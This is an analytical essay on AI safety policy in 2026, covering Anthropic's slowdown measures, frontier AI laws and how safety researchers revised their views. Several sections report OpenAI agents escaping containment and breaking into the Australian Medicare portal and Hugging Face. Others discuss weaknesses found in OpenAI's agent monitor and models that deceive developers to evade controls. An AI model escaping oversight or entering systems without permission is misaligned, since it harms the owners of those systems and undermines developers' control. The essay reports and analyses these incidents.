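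Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. The scores also cover tasks with clear right answers, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of them. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

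Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion about the split. The check would have been useful a few weeks later, when Anthropic said it was shifting effort towards safety.

### A threshold that does not require slowing down

Under Anthropic's current safety policy, a model counts as highly capable if AI has doubled the rate of progress. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also said a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from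 one of the private indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

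The policy promises a delay only in two special situations, so Anthropic can confirm that it is going twice as fast and still continue if competition is close.

Cotra also explains that doubling the rate is a bigger change than it sounds, because it turns a ninefold yearly gain in effective compute into an 81-fold one. Suppose the ninefold gain came from tripling both computing power and the efficiency of training methods. If computing power still only triples, training methods must become 27 times as efficient, which means making three ordinary years of progress on methods in one.

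Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra starts from a range of four to nine times and raises her guess to about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when everyone works faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The calculation is rough, since nobody knows how much labour and experiments each contribute, but it suggests that AI was by then doing a great deal of the work.

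The result surprised some experts. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz had expected a figure close to METR's.

### Employees and executives ask for a slower pace

METR's assessment came out during a campaign for slower progress that many people inside the companies supported. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by the AI Futures Project). The signers included Amodei and several chief scientists and company founders.

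The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed. Critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors, called the signers naive about China, and asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop on its own. The last objection is only partly fair, because the signers were asking governments to prepare for a slowdown. The chief executives among them could order one at their own companies, at least for a while, but many of the other signers could not.

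In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He had grown worried about AI's role in building its successors and about an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. By pacing, he meant taking enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it, without halting training or technical progress. He hoped to gain a year or two before models became critically dangerous.

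His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise make this difficult.
3. The United States and its allies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, including on how to verify it.

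Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had started work. People outside the company need evaluators to tell whether a slowdown is real, but evaluators do not slow anything down by themselves. Anthropic left the limits on speed to the later steps, which depend on other companies and governments.

### What the other companies have done

OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea early. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He said he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had a shared set of safety standards. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) took this as a sign of agreement at the top of the industry, but doubted that such an abstract issue would move politicians.

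There is little evidence that OpenAI has acted on this. It let METR and Redwood Research spend three weeks testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found weaknesses in the version OpenAI used until 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this. Such testing can make fast development safer, but doesn't slow it down.

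A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wrote, without giving a source, that OpenAI had also lost about six weeks that autumn because of safety problems. Even if he is right, having to stop for repairs does not show that OpenAI would choose to slow down. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a training delay or a waiting period like Anthropic's.

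Google DeepMind and xAI appear to have announced even less. Google DeepMind's chief executive suggested in February that no single company could slow down without regulators. That supports having a common rule, but it also gives companies a reason to wait for one. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord in September, but it covers audits and internal controls and sets no limit on speed.

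### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken several steps on its own:

- It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.
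- It moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other safety work.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that these staff had worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well) and running the models. Customers can still use the models Anthropic has already released. Faisal (2026) adds in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

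Pausing general release costs Anthropic sales, but its own researchers can still use those models to build better ones. If the pause lasts, it will also widen the gap between what the public can see and what the company has. Moving staff probably slows capabilities research somewhat, but nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much, especially if AI now does much of the work those people used to do. Of these measures, only the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait have lengths that forecasters can use.

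### Why six weeks may buy only days

Delaying one step postpones the final result only to the extent that other work has to wait for it. While Anthropic puts off pretraining, its researchers can still test new methods, run smaller experiments and improve existing models through reinforcement learning. They lose six weeks of the help that the new model would have given them.

A simplified calculation shows how small that loss can be. Suppose researchers complete one unit of work a day with their current model and would complete two a day with its successor. If they have to do without the successor for 14 days, they complete 14 units instead of 28. Once they have the new model, they make up the missing 14 units in a week, so the 14-day wait has cost them 7 days. In general, the cost is:

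time lost = length of the wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

By this formula, going without a model for six weeks would delay research by 21 days if the model doubles researchers' speed, and by about two and a half days if it makes them only 6 percent faster. Lifland gives a median of two to three days for the pretraining delay, based on a much more detailed quantitative model, but thinks this is slightly too low. An estimate this small makes sense if the company can keep improving its older models almost as quickly in the meantime.

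Anthropic also recovers some of the lost time, because the January run can use whatever its researchers discover before then. If methods improve by a factor of 27 in a year, as in the example from Cotra, they improve by about 46 percent in six weeks. The model Anthropic trains in January should therefore be better than the one it would have trained in November on the same chips.

### Why a two-week wait may buy more

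The 14-day wait applies to every new model, so the delays add up, although a single wait looks much weaker than a six-week delay. If three successive models each double researchers' speed, the three waits delay research by 21 days in all. The total is larger if the same speed-up arrives in many small steps, each with its own wait. As the steps get smaller, the total approaches the length of the wait multiplied by the natural logarithm of the overall speed-up, or about 29 days for an eightfold speed-up.

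The AI Futures Project measured the effect on two milestones. One is a superhuman AI researcher, which would match the best humans at AI research and fully automate it. The other is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives these median delays:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to the AI researcher and 4 weeks to the automation of white-collar work |
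| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to the AI researcher and 3.5 to 5 months to the automation of white-collar work |

The simplified formula helps explain why the same wait postpones the second milestone by more than the first. If a 14-day wait causes a total delay of 14 days, the formula implies that research becomes about 2.7 times faster before the milestone. A total delay of 28 days implies about 7.4 times faster. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up research more will therefore estimate a longer delay from the same rule.

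Longer waits also gain less time per day of waiting. Lifland estimates that, for white-collar work, a 14-day wait gains about 2 days per day of waiting, and a 60- to 90-day wait gains about 1.7. A longer wait also delays later models, so researchers are never as far behind the newest model as they would otherwise be.

The estimates also depend on which models the rule covers. Lifland assumed, generously by his own account, that the 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. Amodei has proposed a law with a wait of that length, but only for models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could avoid such a rule by introducing improvements in steps too small to count as significant. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each version of a model with the last one that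 completed its wait, so that small steps add up until they trigger a new wait.

Under her proposal, a developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a model's weights and could then use that version only for safety tests until the wait was over. She decided against blocking further training during the wait because better methods would accumulate anyway, and because developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Anthropic's 14-day experiment has no legal force, and outsiders will learn whether the company kept to it only if Anthropic or its evaluators tell them.

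### How much did Anthropic give up?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, it could lose almost half that lead in a six-week delay. He also stresses that Anthropic made the decision because it thought the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time, not because an incident forced it to.

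This argument concerns Anthropic's position in the race, so it is compatible with the estimate of two to three days, which concerns when dangerous AI arrives. A company can lose customers and prestige to a rival that launches first even if the field as a whole hardly slows down. If the rival does not slow down too, Anthropic's sacrifice mainly changes which company leads.

Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about whether the sacrifice was real. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public claim would be very risky because an employee would expose it. A third thought that transferring researchers made the sacrifice larger than the delay alone would have. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by letting evaluators publish how it used its chips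 between November and January. That would be close to the check it dropped from METR's assessment.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost the company little, or that it made an accident or harsh regulation less likely. One day's trading is weak evidence for either explanation, but it does not support the idea that markets will punish any company that slows down.

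Even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, its progress over the year would still have been about 1.8 times its old rate. At twice its old pace, it would have made 92 weeks' worth of its earlier progress in the remaining 46 weeks. To return to the old rate, it would have had to stop all work for 26 weeks every year.

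## Did warnings and incidents produce binding law?

Backers of conditional commitments hoped that governments would turn company policies into law. People on all sides of the debate also expected a warning shot (an alarming but limited incident) to make governments act. By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that require the largest developers to have safety policies, but none requires a company to pause. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems. Governments responded with inquiries and bills, but do not appear to have passed any new law as a result.

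### California tries twice

California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a very large model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as an attack causing mass deaths. This ban would have worked much like a conditional pause, since developers would have had to hold back a dangerous model until they reduced the risk. They would also have had to be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

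Newsom then asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models, and legislators based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. In their analysis, legislative staff called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as "very light-touch". Newsom signed it in 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law written specifically for frontier AI safety, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

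Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk before they release a model. According to Brookings, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

### New York and Illinois follow

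New York also began with a stricter bill. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating a weaker text, which became law in March 2026 without the ban. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and sets lower fines.

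The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains unusually direct evidence that company policies influenced the law. In giving their reasons for acting, legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some were not providing consistent information. Supporters of Responsible Scaling Policies had predicted that legislation would follow voluntary policies in this way.

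From January 2027, New York will require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This makes a voluntary commitment a legal duty for as long as it remains in the framework. But a company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, so Anthropic could have dropped its commitment to pause even if the law had already been in force.

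The fines are also small relative to these companies' revenue. The duty to have a framework applies only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue, so the largest fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. That is too little to make a company keep an expensive promise, though the company might also worry about the publicity.

Illinois went further by requiring large developers to have a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

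These rules partly address Dave Karpf's worry about who pays the evaluators, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as Enron did. The auditor checks whether the company has an adequate framework and follows it, not whether a model is safe enough to release, so a company with vague thresholds could pass easily.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template. A company that operates nationwide will have to comply with all three, so together they work somewhat like a national standard, though Congress has not set one.

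### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act has stronger enforcement. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission had to wait another year before it could demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

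Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework for keeping the most serious risks "acceptable" and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

| Law | Published framework | Incident reports | Outside audits | Power to block a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | Yes, yearly | Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk |
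| California, SB 53 | Yes | Within 15 days | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Within 72 hours | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Within 72 hours | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Companies send it to regulators and may publish only a summary | Yes, for serious incidents | The code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall it |

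New York and Illinois forbid large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which lists details such as the company's owners and contacts. The requirement does not depend on how dangerous the model is. Illinois can fine developers $1,000 a day for a missing statement.

### Does any law require a pause?

None of the American laws contains the conditional pause that Evan Hubinger hoped for in 2023. All three states require large developers to define thresholds and describe the safeguards they will apply, but let the developers choose both. If a company wrote a pause into its framework, the state could penalise it for ignoring that commitment, but only until the company removed the commitment.

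The European rules come closest, because the Commission can overrule a company that judges its own risks too leniently. But the Commission does not appear to have ordered a recall in its first four months with that power.

The premise that voluntary policies would become law has therefore held for publishing and reporting, but has so far failed for pausing. Simeon Campos predicted roughly this outcome, but he expected legislators to overlook the difference between strict and loose policies. Legislators in both California and New York did vote to ban the release of dangerous models, but their governors rejected or removed the ban. People who want stricter state laws may therefore need to persuade governors, or outweigh the companies that lobby them, more than educate legislators.

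California's legislature passed SB 1047 a year after Anthropic published its first policy, which is also slight evidence against the idea that company policies held legislators back.

### Two break-ins

The incidents of 2026 test the warning-shot premise. In June, an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and opened public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. In July, OpenAI agents got past the company's containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody is known to have been hurt in either case.

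These events fit the idea of a warning shot well. A leading company had lost control of its own agents, which had entered other organisations' computers without permission. Many people had expected such an incident to persuade sceptics because it would be real rather than a laboratory demonstration.

In Australia, much of the anger was about the months OpenAI took to disclose the breach. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Anthony Albanese's criticism of the delay. The government ordered an urgent review, and OpenAI later admitted to an inquiry that its first responses "fell short", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. The delay was not entirely OpenAI's fault, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays within the government too.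 By November ministers were planning tougher rules, but these were not yet binding.

### How Washington responded

Members of the US House of Representatives responded quickly to the Hugging Face break-in and had a "kill switch" bill ready by 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, explains that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The state laws do not include this power to block a model.

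In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called OpenAI leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Democrats were also questioning the company (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*), so concern about AI escaping human control was no longer confined to one party.

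Hawley also chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. Sam Altman declined his invitation to appear. Hawley suggested making developers liable for the damage their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that existing laws may offer some avenues. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

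Liability would give companies a reason to prevent break-ins, but it is poorly suited to warning shots. Suppose a break-in costs the victim $2 million to clean up, and the same weakness has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage next year, which is an expected loss of $100 million. A court that holds the developer liable for the break-in will charge it $2 million. The developer has a financial reason to fix the larger danger only if it expects to be sued for the larger damage and to be able to pay.

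In September, two left-wing members of Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced the most ambitious proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. Reason magazine reported that by November Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban had become law by early December.

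### Would the state laws have caught these incidents?

California's law was the only one of the three in force when the break-ins happened, and it probably did not require OpenAI to report them. The states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words, and most of the definition depends on death or injury. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the laws limit that term to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

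One part of the definition could apply to an incident without injuries. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies depends on how the agents escaped and on what a court would accept as a materially higher risk. Hacking by an agent that did not try to deceive OpenAI would not be enough.

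The definition therefore leaves out many events that could serve as warnings. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by requiring reports whenever a model breaks into a system its developer does not own. With such a definition and New York's 72-hour deadline, a regulator would have learned of the Medicare breach within days of OpenAI finding out.

### The restriction of June 2026

The federal government had acted much faster a month before the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while only trusted partners could use Mythos. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either one.

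The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. News reports have sometimes said the government took the models off the market for about twenty days, which is nearly right. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The public got Fable back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

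Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026) describes the block as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls it the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let companies voluntarily submit their models for up to a month of security checks before release.

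The government cited national security as its reason for the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that officials feared hostile actors could get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says the order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

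Anthropic thought this was a weak reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it complained that the government's letter did not explain the concern. After further tests, it reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the technique gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it also says government researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

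An official also told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these disputes contributed to the order.

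The restriction had much the same effect as the remedy in Anthropic's own 2025 policy, under which the company would withdraw a model if its protections proved inadequate. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the government then allowed the model back into use. But nobody had set the threshold in advance or published a test that would end the restriction. The order also covered the use of two models and did not stop Anthropic from training others.

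Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. It also warned that government recalls for every narrow way around a safeguard would essentially stop new releases across the industry. A rule that treats trivial flaws like serious ones would do little to direct effort towards the worst dangers, though people who want a pause may welcome the halt in releases.

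### Coercion and company conduct

The June restriction led Anthropic to change its practices within three weeks. Besides adding the new filter, which also blocked harmless requests more often, the company promised to give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to supply staff and computing power for the government's tests and to tell officials quickly about serious ways to bypass its safeguards.

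Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of such techniques. The draft scores four things: how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale could supply the threshold that was missing in June, although for now companies are writing it and using it voluntarily.

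Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The break-ins had a less direct effect on companies. They added to the pressure behind Amodei's call for a slower pace, and the White House Accord covers models that break into other systems. Some real changes followed, such as more access for outside evaluators. But the incidents do not appear to have made any company stop training, and Amodei denied that an incident had prompted Anthropic's delay in November.

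The government used its strongest measure against a technique that had harmed nobody, but did not use it after agents had broken into another company. The law may explain much of this difference. Export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, so they fit a fear of foreign hackers much better than a fear that an American company cannot control its own agents. Officials may also take foreign misuse more seriously than loss of control. If so, another incident like the one at Hugging Face may not be enough, and supporters of the warning-shot premise should say what kind of incident would be.

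### Is it too early to judge?

The incidents have not yet changed the law. The three state laws cannot count as a response to the break-ins, because legislators wrote them before the public knew about either one. Members of Congress have proposed measures that would have seemed extreme in 2023, but these have no legal force unless they pass.

Still, by early December, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face break-in. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and Congress passed strict new rules for auditors and company directors just under eight months later, after a second scandal, at WorldCom, added to the pressure. At that speed, Congress would pass a law in response to the Hugging Face break-in by about March 2027. If it has passed no such law by the end of 2027, it will be much harder to argue that incidents of this size lead to federal law.

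Existing law may produce a binding result sooner. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", though it accepts that the break-in was serious.

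Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission, the only regulator in the table that can recall a dangerous model, could not use that power against a model that escapes before release.

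## How people in the field changed their minds, or did not

When a prediction fails, the person who made it can learn from the failure or explain it away, and outsiders often cannot tell which has happened. During 2026, several people who had helped shape AI safety strategy announced that they had changed their minds. Some of their critics said that events had proved their own views right, and those claims also need checking.

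### Four signs of a real change

Four signs suggest that people have changed a belief because of evidence:

- They put a prediction on record beforehand, so nobody has to rely on their memory.
- They admit a specific error, such as overestimating how fast governments would act.
- They change their plans or their spending.
- They make a new prediction that others can check, as Lakatos asked of scientists who repair a failed theory.

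People can change their minds honestly without showing all four signs. A company can also change its plans because the new ones are more profitable, then describe the change as learning. Still, each sign is harder to produce than a general remark about having learned a lot.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts respond when they turn out to be wrong. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He asked some of them in advance how likely an event would be if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival's view was. Their answers implied how much they should change their minds once the outcome was known. Those who turned out to be wrong usually changed their minds much less than that and defended their original view.

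Tetlock listed seven defences. At least five have close parallels in the arguments about Anthropic's 2026 policy, in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi:

| Defence | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| I was nearly right | Oliver Habryka, who favours direct regulation, says California's vetoed SB 1047 was the closest anyone came to it |
| I was wrong only about timing | Habryka says political support takes a while to build, so he would have been surprised to see many useful laws by now |
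| Something unexpected happened | Holden Karnofsky says companies began adopting RSPs when the prospects for strict regulation seemed to be near their peak |
| The conditions for my forecast never arose | Evan Hubinger says his case for RSPs always depended on governments turning them into law |
| It was a mistake worth making | Drake Thomas of Anthropic says that trying rigid rules voluntarily kept a bad idea from becoming law |

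Any of these defences can be true. Hubinger's is stronger than most because he had stated his condition in 2023. Tetlock objected to selective use, because experts whose forecasts came true seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong. A critic of Anthropic appears in the table twice, so the habit is not limited to the company's defenders.

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a more famous study, suggests that failure can make believers more fervent. Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small group around Dorothy Martin, who expected a great flood in December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. They reported that the group responded to the failed prophecy by seeking converts. In 2025, Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to challenge this account. He found that the group had sought converts well before the date, that it broke up soon afterward, and that Martin recanted. He also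 found that the researchers had interfered with the group. If he is right, people gave up their belief in the standard example of clinging to a failed prediction, so the case is a poor reason to assume that Anthropic's supporters or opponents can't learn.

### MIRI gives up on its own research

MIRI changed its plans more than any other organisation in this debate. In December 2020 it announced that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed, in the sense that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. By 2024 it ranked policy first among its priorities, public communication second and research third.

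MIRI's admission that its 2017 programme had failed was specific, and the change that followed was a sacrifice, since MIRI had built its reputation on technical research. Its earlier predictions are harder to assess because it had kept most of the programme private. Outsiders had to take its word both that the work was promising and that it had failed.

The new strategy is also difficult to test, because nobody can safely check MIRI's central claim that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. People can still check whether MIRI's warnings are moving governments towards a treaty. MIRI could say, for instance, how many heads of government it expects to endorse a halt by the end of 2028, and what it will do if none have. Without such a forecast, its supporters can treat every year without a treaty as a reason to issue more warnings.

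### What METR was for

Habryka believes that around 2023 the field had to choose between asking governments to slow AI directly and asking companies and governments for conditional commitments, and that it was a mistake to put most of its resources into the second plan. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research developed tests that could serve as the conditions, while people inside companies and governments worked on the actions those conditions would trigger. In early 2026 he concluded that "if-then commitments are dead" and urged people to reconsider their jobs.

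Beth Barnes, METR's founder, replied that the organization's broad purpose had been fairly constant. That purpose was to keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise, by working out how dangerous current and upcoming systems are and explaining this neutrally. She added that her memory was not great, and that she might once have put more emphasis on conditional commitments.

In 2023, *Responsible Scaling Policies*, by ARC Evals (now METR), called such policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. It presented better testing as a way to help companies carry them out. The version now on METR's website makes a more modest claim. METR expects good policies to reduce risk compared with business as usual, and describes them as a first step.

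However, Karnofsky points out that interest in testing came before interest in conditional commitments, so Barnes was not inventing a purpose after the fact. One of the aims Barnes listed was for alarming incidents to be publicised and analysed well, and METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in a few months later. METR also has no reason to apologise for trusting voluntary promises, since it wrote in 2023 that they would not be enough. Its present purpose has the same weakness as MIRI's, because no date or result would show that it had failed.

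### Habryka's 60 percent

When another commenter said he was exaggerating how much effort had gone into the conditional plan, Habryka estimated that it had taken around 60 percent of the field's talent and funding. This was his impression, and he cited no staff lists or grant totals.

Barnes answered that only two or three of METR's employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter then named fourteen METR staff, including Barnes, who had long been part of the AI safety world. She accepted that she had initially overstated her claim, but said most of the fourteen had come from grantmaking, policy, part-time projects or university. For comparison, she named about thirty people at Anthropic with experience in technical safety. The dispute was partly about whom to count, because Habryka thinks organisers and communicators are more valuable than additional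 technical researchers.

Karnofsky also thought the estimate was off, because most people in AI safety worked on neither testing nor commitments. Habryka replied that almost half of the field's talent was at Anthropic, and that the RSP had guided most safety work there in 2024 and 2025. Karnofsky, who worked there, said this did not sound "remotely right". Habryka then conceded that he had overstated the ratios and estimated that the RSP accounted for 15 to 20 percent of the work at Anthropic.

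Habryka's revised figures make his original estimate hard to defend for the field as a whole. If half of the talent is at Anthropic and the RSP accounts for at most 20 percent of the work there, Anthropic contributes at most 10 percentage points. To reach 60 percent, everyone outside Anthropic would have to be working on tests or commitments. The estimate could still be roughly right for the much smaller field outside the companies, which may be what he first had in mind. Funders could settle much of this by sorting their grants since 2023 by purpose.

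Habryka also wrote that no company or country had signed on to if-then commitments. This is wrong as stated, because sixteen companies signed one in Seoul in 2024. He could fairly say that most of those companies never made the commitment specific enough to bind them.

### Two supporters reconsider

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger called good RSPs "basically necessary as a first step". In 2026 he changed his position and advised giving that case less weight, because he no longer expected governments to act on it. A single law requiring conditional pauses would refute that prediction.

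He admits that a condition of his plan failed but does not explain why he misjudged the chance that it would hold. He had also thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause. His explanation about governments does not account for that forecast, because Anthropic could have paused without any law.

Another commenter told Habryka that his perspective on RSPs had "aged better than mine", and planned to write about "how I was wrong and why". This was probably Ryan Greenblatt, because the commenter was comparing positions the two had taken in one earlier post, and Greenblatt was Habryka's partner in the 2023 dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*.

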